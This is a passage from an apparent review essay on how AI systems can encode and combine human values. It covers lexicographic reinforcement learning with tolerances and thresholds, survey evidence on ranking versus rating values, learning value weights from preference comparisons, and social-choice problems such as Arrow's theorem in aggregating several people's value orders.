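Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a tolerance τ. In each state, the program keeps every action whose estimated value on the first reward is within τ of the best. From those, it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the second reward, and so on:

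keep action a if Qᵢ(a) ≥ (the highest Qᵢ among the remaining actions) − τ

Here Qᵢ(a) is the estimated value of action a on reward i. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the program learns strict priority if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. (This presumably means actions with different values, since an exact tie would rule out every positive τ.) They acknowledge that designers generally cannot know this difference in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove a limit on the eventual loss for each of the top two rewards:

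loss ≤ τ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of τ = 0.1, the loss in the top reward can reach 10, a hundred times the tolerance, because the rule designed to protect that reward still allows a small loss at every step, and these losses add up.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) distinguish slacks from thresholds. A slack limits how far an option may fall short of the best available, as when a traveller accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest. A threshold is a fixed level beyond which improvement no longer matters, such as arriving within 30 minutes. Slacks and thresholds can also be applied to four border regimes.

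| Regime | Average crossing time | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 minutes | 20% |
| Q | 11.5 minutes | 60% |
| R | 13 minutes | 80% |
| S | 28 minutes | 99% |

If free movement ranks first, strict priority selects P. A slack of 20% allows crossing times of up to 12 minutes and selects Q. A threshold of 30 minutes admits all four regimes and selects S. The order of the values is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on the size of the slack or threshold.

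Slacks can also produce cycles. If any two regimes within 20% of each other count as tied on time, Q beats P and R beats Q because they find more weapons, but P beats R because it is much faster. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced similar cycles in experiments published in 1969. Measuring the slack from the fastest regime avoids the cycle but makes the choice depend on which regimes are available. Without P, the limit is 13.8 minutes and R wins. Adding P lowers the limit to 12 minutes, so Q wins. Thresholds avoid both problems. Tercan and Prabhu add that the slacks for which earlier researchers proved convergence are usually too tight to express what users want.

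### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still use such numbers, but in different places. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps all actions within a small slack of the best at each priority level. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) analyses repeated choices between options with unknown rewards, and includes a trade-off parameter that affects the guaranteed limits on losses for lower objectives but not for the top one.

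Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, criticise earlier methods for requiring designers to tune thresholds to the scale of the rewards. Their method adjusts the program's behaviour in small steps, each time looking for the direction that best serves the lowest-priority objective without making any higher one worse. The lower objective can therefore improve without an exact tie on the higher ones, and the default tolerance is zero.

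Qiu and colleagues tested this only in a simple navigation task. The agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach two goals in order of priority. When they swapped the goals' priorities, the agent changed its route. The full method also works on a randomly chosen number of the top priorities in each training step. With zero tolerance but without this feature, the agent favoured the lower-priority goal.

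*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies strict priority to norms. One version of its agent first minimises the expected number of norm violations, then non-compliance with norms that count as defeated, and only then maximises its reward. Like anti-lex-cel, this treats all violations as equal. But expected numbers are continuous, so the agent prefers an expected 0.010 violations to 0.011, whatever the difference in reward.

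Language-model researchers have also turned priorities into a single score. *SPA* (2025) multiplies the score for the first objective, such as safety, by a large number λ and adds the score for the second, such as usefulness. A finite λ reproduces strict priority only if safety differences have a minimum size and usefulness differences have a maximum size.

A badly placed threshold can reverse the priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes what it calls a lexicographic reward for training a model to generate scientific ideas, with five primary and four secondary criteria. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria scores one point for each primary criterion it meets and none for secondary criteria. Any other idea scores one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore scores 5, less than the 7 scored by an idea that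 meets three primary and all four secondary criteria.

### How much of the ordinal position is left

A tolerance or threshold requires less information than a full set of weights. An official can say that crossing times under 30 minutes are good enough without saying how many minutes of waiting a found weapon is worth. The top-ranked value also keeps some protection, because no number of safety gains can justify a regime that exceeds the threshold if another regime meets it.

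But choosing the number sensibly requires comparing the values, in this case weighing the delay against the extra weapons found. A 20% slack allows an extra two minutes to find 1% more weapons but rules out an extra three minutes to find all of them. The ordinal method's yes-or-no answer depends on a similar cut-off, so the method can rely on an order alone only after someone has chosen that cut-off.

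Tolerances also work badly when the method counts norms. The smallest possible tolerance is one norm, and the border example has only one norm for free movement. Even that tolerance would make free movement irrelevant, and the method would choose the three checks. A country that wants to protect free movement without giving it absolute priority needs a finer measure than a count.

Value orderings and weights could be combined by setting a threshold for the top value and using weights among the options that meet it. With a 30-minute limit on waiting and no weights, regime S beats regime R because its extra 15 minutes of waiting are ignored. With weights, S would win only if finding 99% of weapons instead of 80% were worth those 15 minutes.

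## Whether people can rank values more reliably than weigh them

A designer who wants to combine a threshold with weights needs someone to supply the numbers, and researchers who favor value orderings doubt that people can do this well. In 2020, Serramia and colleagues wrote that turning qualitative information into numbers is prone to errors and biases. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues added that degrees of promotion are difficult to find and can bias the selection.

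The two papers offer little evidence that people can rank values more reliably than weigh them. For its claim about errors and biases, the 2020 paper cites only a short survey by Ganesh Ram Santhanam of qualitative optimisation in software engineering. Neither paper reports a test in which people both ranked and weighed values.

The claim also covers two tasks, judging how much each value matters and judging how much each norm promotes each value. The two schools ask for much the same thing on the first task, since the 2018 numerical method of Serramia and colleagues also started from an order of the values. It differed from the ordinal method mainly on the second task, where it required degrees of promotion. Psychologists have studied the first task for decades, so the best evidence is about the task that matters less to the dispute.

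### Ranking and rating in surveys

Milton Rokeach's Value Survey of 1967 asks people to put each of two lists of 18 values in order of importance. One list contains end states, such as freedom and equality, and the other contains ways of behaving, such as honesty. Shalom Schwartz's later survey asks people to rate more than fifty values, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. People can give two values the same rating in Schwartz's survey, but Rokeach's does not allow ties.

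*The Measurement of Values for Children* reviews early studies that measured Rokeach's values with both rankings and ratings. The two methods gave similar orders when averaged over a sample, but agreed much less for individual people, mainly because ratings allow ties. Rankings were slightly more stable when the same people answered again later. Ratings were somewhat better at predicting things outside the questionnaire, such as behaviour (predictive validity). *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also reports evidence that ratings are more valid.

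The evidence on ease goes against the ordinal school. One estimate in the review is that ranking takes three times as long as rating, and ranking also demands more concentration. But ranking gets harder as the list gets longer, so an official with five values has a much easier task than Rokeach's respondents had.

When people rate values, they tend to consider every value on the list desirable, so their answers bunch at the top of the scale. The psychologist Norman Feather suggested that because rating is easier than ranking, it may also make people less willing to decide which values matter more. Subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers corrects for generous raters but doesn't break ties. Having people rank the values before rating them reduced ties and bunching among college students but not among their parents.

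Whether a questionnaire allows these ties can decide which norms are selected. Suppose an official rates both safety and free movement as extremely important. In the border example, the ordinal method then selects three safety checks. If the questionnaire had forced the official to rank the two values, and free movement had narrowly come first, the border would have opened. A forced ranking is better if the official has a preference but didn't bother to state it, but it records a preference that doesn't exist if the official considers the values equal.

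The 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, included an experiment comparing rating with ranking, using 13 qualities that parents might want in a child, such as honesty, good manners and an interest in how and why things happen. Some respondents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Others chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. Their choices sort the qualities into five classes of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1. This is a ranking with ties, as the ordinal method requires, but the questionnaire fixes how many ties there are.

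Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that the two formats gave a similar order of the qualities for the sample as a whole but differed in their latent structure, the underlying dimensions that explain why some answers go together. In rankings, for example, the sociologist Melvin Kohn had found a dimension that runs from obedience to self-direction. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, investigated the discrepancy with data from 466 adults in the same survey. The hypothesis, which research on parents' values had cast doubt on, is that values should correlate with each other and with other variables in the same way whichever format a survey uses.

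Part of the discrepancy comes from arithmetic. A person's ranks always add up to the same total, so moving one value up pushes others down. With five values whose ranks vary equally across people, the average correlation between two values must be −0.25, whatever people believe. Ratings have no fixed total, and people who rate everything highly create positive correlations. A designer who wants a society's average order can therefore use either format, but a single official's order depends more on the format.

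None of these studies asked people for weights. When a respondent calls honesty "extremely important" and neatness "fairly important", the researcher assigns the scores of 5 and 3. The results do not show whether an official could reliably say that free movement matters twice as much as safety, or that a passport check promotes safety to a degree of 0.6.

### How stable a stated order is

Rokeach reported in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) that when students repeated the ranking after 14 to 16 months, the median correlation between a student's two orders was 0.69 for end states and 0.61 for ways of behaving. Psychologists would call this fairly stable, but it is less reassuring for a lexicographic method because the usual rank correlation treats every place in the order equally. With five values, swapping the first and second still leaves a correlation of 0.9, and moving the first to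 third place leaves 0.7, yet either change could switch the resulting norm from an open border to a controlled one.

A method that uses weights is less sensitive to small changes of mind than one that uses orders. If an official gives free movement 0.51 and safety 0.49 one year and reverses them the next, the scores of the norm systems barely change, and only a close decision could change. The ordinal method would switch absolute priority from free movement to safety. So even if people state orders more reliably than weights, a method that uses orders may give less reliable results.

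A change of situation can also alter the order. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, note that value-systems researchers generally treat values as context-specific. In their example, someone prefers local asparagus to cheaper lettuce because the asparagus is more sustainable there, which suggests that sustainability outranks economy in that region. Under their definition of a value, how an action is judged against that value can also depend on the context, so the links between norms and values can vary too. In surveys such as Rokeach's, people instead answer questions about the guiding principles in their lives. An official's answers are weak evidence of how the official would rank safety and free movement at a particular airport during an epidemic.

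### Inferring values from choices

A designer can also infer people's values from their choices. This avoids asking for an order or a weight, but choices show little about how people rank the options they reject. If an official always opens the border, the designer can't tell whether that official prefers an ID check to a passport check. Comparisons between pairs of options, including poor ones, provide this missing information.

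Many methods take these comparisons as input and return numbers. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives options A and B scores a and b and assumes:

probability of preferring A to B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If people prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the model gives A a score about 1 higher than B's. It estimates the size of this difference from how inconsistent the answers are, assuming that people disagree or waver more when two options are closer in value. If people prefer A in all 100 comparisons, a larger difference always fits the data slightly better, so no finite estimate is best. The model therefore couldn't estimate the sizes of differences from a perfectly reliable ranking.

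Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula differently. They first learn how well each course of action serves each value, and then learn how much weight a particular agent gives each value. In their running example, a driver chooses between two routes. The routes' scores are negative because they measure time and fuel.

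| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the highway. A lexicographic driver who put efficiency first would take the city centre. The highway has the higher total as long as efficiency has less than 8/3 times the weight of sustainability, so an observer can infer an upper limit on that ratio from the driver's choice. Further choices between other routes narrow the range.

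The inference works only if the sizes of the scores are right. Suppose the city centre scored −1.3 on sustainability instead of −2.0. The highway would still be the more sustainable route, but choosing it would now imply a very different ratio, with efficiency having less than a third of the weight of sustainability.

To learn the sizes, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask experts how strongly one course of action beats another on a single value. The answer is a number y between 0 and 1:

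y = e^A(τ) / (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′))

Here τ and τ′ are the two courses of action, and A is each one's true alignment with the value. For efficiency, the city centre scores 0.3 higher than the highway, so y = 0.57. An expert who said only that the city centre is faster would not have given enough information.

A neural network then estimates the alignment of every step, and the estimates for a course of action add up to its total. The network computes its own prediction p with the same formula, and training reduces the average of this loss over all comparisons:

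loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals y, which happens when the estimated difference between two courses of action equals the true difference. If a chain of comparisons connects all the examples, the learned totals can differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect any choice.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that experts who cannot state y give ratings on a scale instead, and that these ratings replace A in the formula. On a five-point scale, comparing a 5 with a 4 then gives y = 0.73, and so does comparing a 2 with a 1. The formula therefore treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the raters never said that the steps were equal.

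The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights for the values and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this agent and the observed one take each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

### How well the method recovers weights

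Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). The second uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and the values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For each value, the first stage of the method used 10,000 comparisons in the fire simulation and 7,000 in the road simulation. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and checked the results on 1,000 random pairs of courses of action.

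After the first stage, the learned scores correctly predicted 98.7% to 99.5% of preferences for firefighters and 100% for drivers, across a range of weights. The second stage recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002. For ten simulated drivers, it correctly predicted between 95.0% and 99.8% of preferences, but some of the weights it recovered were far from the true values. The table shows four of the drivers, with weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency in that order.

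| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The errors arise because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. Different weights on efficiency and sustainability can therefore produce the same routes, and when they do, observing the driver cannot show which weights are correct.

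These results give some support to those who prefer orderings to weights. For all ten drivers, the learned weights ranked any two values correctly whenever their true weights differed, even when the learned weights were off by more than 0.2. But the method almost never returns a tie. The driver in the last row cares equally about all three values, yet a designer who kept only the order of the learned weights would give comfort strict priority because of a difference of 0.016.

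The task was also easier with simulated agents than it would be with people, because the agents combined their values by adding weighted scores, as the method assumes, and the algorithm received their complete decision rules instead of a sample of their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that they have tried a similar approach with purely qualitative preferences on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences. They leave for future work people whose priorities change with context, such as a driver who generally puts efficiency first but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

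The method's weights therefore depend on the experts' graded answers and on three assumptions about the agent: the alignment of a course of action is the sum of the alignments of its steps, the agent adds up the values with fixed positive weights, and the agent chooses whatever scores best, considering other motives only to break ties. If a border official opened the border out of habit or under pressure from an airline, the algorithm would assign a high weight to free movement.

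### What 20 norms and 5 values require

The table compares what a decision maker has to supply for 20 candidate norms and 5 values. Five values form ten pairs. If the decision maker answers consistently, seven well-chosen comparisons are enough to order the values, but asking about all ten pairs can reveal inconsistencies.

| Method | Judgements about the values | Judgements linking norms to values |
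|---|---|---|
| Additive, 2017 | strict order | 100 yes-or-no answers |
| Additive, 2018 | order that may leave gaps | 100 degrees from −1 to 1 |
| Additive with stated weights | 4 numbers (the fifth follows if the weights add up to 1) | 100 degrees from −1 to 1 |
| Additive, from judgements of actions | order with ties | up to 200 scores from −1 to 1, and the factor λ for permissions |
| Ordinal, 2020 and 2021 | order with ties | 100 yes-or-no answers |
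| Multi-criteria lex-cel | order with ties | 100 labels |
| Learning from comparisons and behaviour | none, but needs a record of choices | 35,000 to 50,000 graded comparisons, at the scale of the simulations |

The number in the last row does not depend on how many norms there are, because the experts compare courses of action. It could also be much smaller. If alignment is a weighted sum of known features, such as fuel and time, the experts need only one more course of action than there are features, provided the courses are well chosen. With three features, they would need four routes for each value.

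The other methods also need the relations between the norms, and 20 norms form 190 pairs. An official who uses the ordinal method and considers every pair makes 300 judgements, only ten of which concern the order of the values. The 100 yes-or-no answers deserve more attention than they have received, especially the 20 about the most preferred value, because one of these can override everything ranked below that value. An official who gets each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

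Degrees limit the damage from a small mistake but do not remove it. With five strictly ordered values, the 2017 formula gives the top value a utility of 16 and the bottom value a utility of 1. An error of 0.1 in a norm's degree for the top value changes the norm's score by 1.6, which is more than it could gain by fully promoting the bottom value. Under either method, an official with limited time should check the links to the top value first.

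## How the value orderings of many agents can be combined

The ordinal method of Serramia and colleagues starts from one value system for the whole society. Officials who each rank the values reliably may still rank them differently, so someone has to combine their orderings into one before lex-cel can rank any norms.

A rule that uses only value orders can use the number of agents who prefer one value to another and the place each agent gives each value. It can't compare the strength of agents' preferences, because the orders don't show whether Ana's preference for free movement over safety is stronger than Carla's opposite preference.

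### When the majority runs in a circle

Suppose three officials rank three values as follows.

| Official | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | free movement | privacy | safety |
| Ben | privacy | safety | free movement |
| Carla | safety | free movement | privacy |

Ana and Carla prefer free movement to privacy, Ana and Ben prefer privacy to safety, and Ben and Carla prefer safety to free movement. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so there is no ranking that lex-cel could use.

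Voting on the values two at a time would produce a winner, but the order of the votes would determine which one. If the officials first compare free movement with privacy and then compare the winner with safety, safety wins. If they start with privacy and safety, free movement wins.

If three agents each pick one of the six strict orders of three values at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a circular majority ranking. Such circles may be rarer in real societies, because they occur only if each value is ranked last by at least one agent. If nobody ranks safety last, the number of agents is odd, and no agent ranks values as tied, majority comparison always puts the three values in order.

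### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Applied to values, his theorem covers every rule that takes the rankings of two or more agents over three or more values and returns a result for the society. No rule meets all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted orders*: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the agents might have.
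- *Collective ranking*: the result is always a ranking of the values, possibly with ties.
- *Unanimity*: if every agent prefers one value to another, so does the society.
- *Independence*: the society's comparison of two values depends only on how each agent compares those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no agent whose preferences the society always follows, whatever the others prefer.

The three officials' orders also show how the proof works. Suppose Ana and Ben can settle any comparison on which they agree. Both prefer privacy to safety, so the society does too. If the society also ranks free movement above safety, it follows Ana against the other two. If it doesn't, safety ranks at least level with free movement, so privacy must rank above free movement, and the society follows Ben against the other two. Either way, one official wins a comparison alone. By independence, that official wins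 that comparison however anyone ranks the third value, and a further step extends this power to every other pair of values. The full proof starts with the group of all agents, which can settle any comparison because of unanimity, and shrinks the group in this way until one agent is left.

Any method of combining orders must therefore violate at least one condition. Majority comparison does not always produce a collective ranking. Most other voting rules violate independence, so adding a new value to the list can reverse the order of two old ones.

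### Why numbers alone do not help

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that asking for utilities instead of orders, as the additive school might, does not avoid the theorem unless the utilities can be compared between persons.

Suppose Ana gives free movement 10 and safety 0, while Carla gives safety 10 and free movement 8. When their scores are added, free movement leads by 18 to 10. But the unit of Carla's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying her scores by ten would represent her preferences equally well. Safety would then lead by 100 to 90.

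A rule that doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the agents' scales must give the same result after any change in the unit or zero point of one agent's scale. Such changes can turn Carla's 10 and 8 into any other two numbers, as long as safety's score stays higher. If the society's comparison of two values depends only on the agents' scores for those two, the rule can therefore use only which value each agent scores higher. This is ordinal information, so Arrow's theorem applies.

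If units of utility are comparable between persons, adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. Comparable levels of utility are also enough, because a society can then rank options by how well off its worst-off member would be under each, without knowing how large the differences are. Comparisons between persons therefore make it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, even without cardinal information.

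Designers often make weights comparable by requiring each agent's weights to add up to 1. This is a reasonable way to give every agent the same total influence, but it doesn't measure how much each agent cares. It also violates independence. Suppose one official gives safety 0.6 and free movement 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Free movement leads by 1.2 to 0.8. The society then adds privacy, to which the first official gives 0 and the second gives 0.8. The second official divides the remaining 0.2 between the other two values in the same proportion as before. Safety now leads free movement by 0.64 to 0.56, although neither official has changed their mind about those two values.

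### A consensus at the smallest distance

In 2025, Abia and colleagues knew of only one method for aggregating value systems. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, had introduced a numerical method, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, developed it further. It looks for the consensus R with the smallest distance from the agents' own judgements:

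distance = (the sum of wᵢ · |Rᵢ(j) − R(j)|ᵖ over all agents i and values j)^(1/p)

Here Rᵢ(j) is agent i's judgement of value j, such as its rank or weight, and wᵢ is the agent's influence. The designer chooses p, which determines how much large disagreements count. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the consensus utilitarian when p = 1, because it minimises total disagreement, and egalitarian when p = ∞, because it minimises the largest disagreement.

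The following example shows the effect on a single value. Five equally influential officials give safety weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| p | Consensus weight | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (the median) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 (the mean) | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| ∞ | 0.50 (midway between the extremes) | 1.60 | 0.40 |

With p = 1, the official at 0.9 could raise that weight to 1 without affecting the consensus. With p = ∞, the same exaggeration would raise the consensus to 0.55, so the egalitarian rule protects outliers but also rewards them for overstating their views. The formula no longer includes the influence weights at p = ∞, so if the agents are countries with influence in proportion to their population, the egalitarian consensus treats a small country like a large one.

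The method assumes that moving 0.1 away from one's own weight is the same size of concession for every agent. It therefore assumes the comparison between persons that Sen's result calls for, rather than deriving it. Distance is also an imperfect measure of what an agent loses, since a small change in the weights may change which norm is chosen and a large one may not.

The general formula also accepts ordinal input, as a yes or no for each pair of values. With p = 1, the closest answer for each pair is the majority's, so the three officials' circle returns unless the designer requires the consensus to be an order.

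Lera-Leri and colleagues merge the agents' interpretations of the values separately from their preferences among those values, since people may agree that respect matters but disagree about what shows it. At a funeral, for example, wearing black is respectful in Western cultures, while many Asian cultures favour white. If half the mourners score black at 1 for respect and the other half at −1, the average is 0. This consensus would mean that the colour doesn't matter, although none of the mourners believes that.

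Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on two sets of data. One came from a 2020 consultation on energy policy, in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six policy options. The other came from the European Values Study, which the researchers used to estimate value systems for whole countries. In both cases, changing p changed the consensus value system. The researchers also measured how much the majority loses when the consensus moves towards the minority. This loss differed between the two cases, so a designer would need to examine it for each society. Choosing p is itself a moral judgement, and the agents may disagree about that too.

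### Borda, Kemeny and criteria

Under the Borda rule, each agent gives a value one point, plus one more for every value the agent ranks below it. In the circular example, all three values tie at 6 points. The Kemeny rule selects the order that disagrees with the agents on the fewest pairs of values, summed over all agents. In the example, the three officials' own orders tie with four disagreements each, the lowest possible number.

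A Borda tie puts the values in one class, so norms are ranked by how many of those values they promote. After a Kemeny tie, somebody has to pick one of the three orders, which gives one official's favourite value strict priority.

Both rules violate independence. Suppose two officials prefer free movement to safety and a third prefers safety. Free movement leads by 5 Borda points to 4. The society then adds privacy and quiet to the list. The first two officials rank both below safety, and the third ranks both between safety and free movement. Safety now leads free movement by 10 to 9, although each official still ranks those two values in the same order. Anyone who can add values to the list can therefore influence the order. The Kemeny rule would still put free movement first here, because it never ranks one value directly above another that a majority prefers.

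Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025), in *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, study how a group can choose a voting rule when each member ranks the properties that a voting rule should have. Norm selection has the same form, with values in place of properties and norms in place of voting rules. They formalise two methods that Hannu Nurmi proposed in 2015, both of which start from the properties' Borda scores. The first keeps the voting rules that have the top-scoring property, then those that also have the second, and so on until the next step would eliminate all of them. The second adds up the scores of each voting rule's properties and picks the rule with the highest total.

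In one example, three people rank six properties of voting rules, giving Borda scores of 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8. Both methods select the same two of seven voting rules, and these two have every property except the one with 9 points. But the methods can easily disagree. Under the first method, a norm that promoted only the top value would beat one that promoted only the second and third values, but under the second method it would lose by 13 points to 23. So even when every agent supplies only an order, there is still a dispute about whether lower values can together compensate for a higher one.

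Suzuki and colleagues connect Nurmi's first method to the intersection initial segment rule, which they prove is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms, including independence of the worst set and its counterpart for the best class. The rule counts only an unbroken run from the top, so it is stricter than lex-cel. In the voting example, Dodgson's rule has three of the six properties but lacks the top one, so it ranks no higher than a rule with none of them.

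### Merging values or merging rankings of norms

A society can also apply lex-cel and anti-lex-cel to each agent's value order separately, which gives one ranking of norm systems per agent, and then combine those rankings. The agents don't have to provide any further information, but the selected norms can differ from those selected when the value orders are merged first.

Suppose Ana changes her mind and moves safety up to second place. The border has two candidate norms, which cannot both be adopted. One obliges everyone to pass a security check and promotes safety. The other permits everyone to pass unchecked and promotes free movement and privacy.

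| Official | Value order | Preferred norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | free movement, safety, privacy | permission |
| Ben | privacy, safety, free movement | permission |
| Carla | safety, free movement, privacy | check |

If the officials merge the value orders first, safety beats each of the other values by two to one, and free movement beats privacy. Majority comparison, Borda and Kemeny all rank safety first, free movement second and privacy third, so the ordinal method selects the check. If the officials instead merge their rankings of the norms, the permission wins by two to one. Safety is the best compromise among the values, but only one official ranks it first, and the permission serves the other two officials' favourite values.

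Ana also has a reason to hide her change of mind. If she reports her old order, with safety last, the circle returns and Borda ties all three values. The permission then promotes two values of equal rank and the check promotes only one, so Ana gets the norm she prefers.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, adopt a principle that supports merging later. Abia and colleagues proposed the principle, which requires decisions based on a consensus to stay as close as possible to those that each individual's value system would produce. By that standard, the check is a poor choice, since two of the three officials would have decided otherwise. But a society that merges its values first has one public order, which it can apply to the next set of norms and which citizens can cite when they challenge a decision. Separate votes on norms may follow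 different priorities from year to year.

Merging later does not avoid Arrow's problem. If three mutually exclusive norms each promote a different one of the three values, each official ranks the norms in the same order as the values, and the original cycle recurs.

Voting on one norm at a time can also produce an unsound system, even if every official supports a sound one. The majority will never enact two exclusive norms in this case, because any two norms with majority support share at least one supporter. But it can violate conditions that involve three norms. Suppose three officials each support a different two of the customs-form duties for citizens, residents and visitors. Each duty gets two votes out of three, so all three pass, although a sound system cannot contain all three. The society can fix this by enacting the general duty to fill in the form instead. There would be no such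 fix if the problem were a budget that covered only two norms.

Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, takes another route, which goes from several rankings of groups directly to one ranking of their members. His examples concern researchers whose joint work different fields rank differently, but the groups could equally be norm systems that different officials rank. He considers three ways in which the result should hold together:

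- If one batch of officials puts norm a above norm b, and another batch does too, both batches together should do the same.
- The same should hold when each official's ranking is split by its contents, for example into norm systems with and without a security check.
- If one ranking ends with the norm system at which another begins, joining them into a single ranking should change nothing.

Suzuki proves that any two of these requirements, in the forms he studies, conflict if a rule must also meet some natural conditions such as neutrality. He also shows that no extension of lex-cel to several rankings can satisfy even one of these requirements and keep all of lex-cel's familiar properties.

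His own solution weakens the requirements and follows a rule of Sen's, under which society prefers one option to another only if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. All other pairs tie. Under this rule, the three officials' values would all tie, before and after Ana changes her mind. The rule can also produce a result that anti-lex-cel could not use as a ranking. If everyone prefers safety to free movement, but one official ranks privacy above both and another ranks it below both, privacy ties with each of them even though safety ranks above free movement.

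### Keeping several value systems

Some researchers doubt that a society should have a single value system. Value-based argumentation already keeps a separate value order for each audience, and recent methods are designed to find such audiences in data.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let each agent state how far a consensus may depart from its own views. In their example, four friends rate driving alone and sharing a car from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. One friend rates driving alone 7 and sharing 1 on every value, and another does the reverse. Averaging these two friends' ratings gives 4 for both options on every value, which represents neither friend's views.

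The method links agents whose views are close enough. Linked agents repeatedly move towards each other's current proposals, but each is also pulled back towards its own starting point, more strongly for values that matter more to it. A link breaks when an agreement would go beyond what an agent accepts. For example, two of the friends rate the safety of driving alone at 3, but safety has a weight of 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other. Changing the rating by one point lowers the first friend's utility by 1/(1 − 0.6)² = 6.25 units and the second's by only about 2.

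Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the same two sources as Lera-Leri and colleagues, the energy consultation and the European Values Study, and reported substantially higher individual utilities than with existing methods. Part of this gain comes from defining utility as closeness to an agent's own value system. Under that definition, smaller groups tend to score higher, and agents that reached no agreement with others would score highest.

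*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a society agrees on what its values mean but contains groups that weigh them differently. The paper uses data on 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom chose between two train routes nine times. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the value system that best predicts their choices and adjusting each value system to fit its members. It is designed to represent people's choices well while keeping the groups' value systems distinct.

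A single value system represented 80.7% of choices on average, two represented 81.5%, and three represented 84.5%. The table shows the three groups, averaged over ten runs.

| Average size | Main weights | Choices represented | Members compared with the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% | fewer business trips |
| 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% | business trips 2.4 times as common |
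| 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% | shopping trips almost twice as common, income 9% lower |

The algorithm had no information about income or the purpose of the trips, so these differences suggest that the groups are real. The evidence for three groups in particular is weaker. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, and two groups scored best on the researchers' own measure of quality. The researchers preferred three because adding a second group had barely improved the fit.

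The large weight on comfort is also open to doubt. In 28% of comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the algorithm was free to decide which was more comfortable. It may have labelled whichever route people chose as the more comfortable one. A model without any values, trained on everyone's choices together, represented 96.4% of them. That model may have partly memorised the answers, since everyone compared different trips, but its higher score suggests that many of the choices three value systems fail to represent are not due to disagreement between groups.

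*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. The new version also collects further comparisons from agents while it learns. The researchers tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems and 28 simulated drivers with 14 value systems, using comparisons left out of training.

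| Method | Firefighters' preferences represented | Drivers' preferences represented |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Earlier method without explicit groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| 2026 method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

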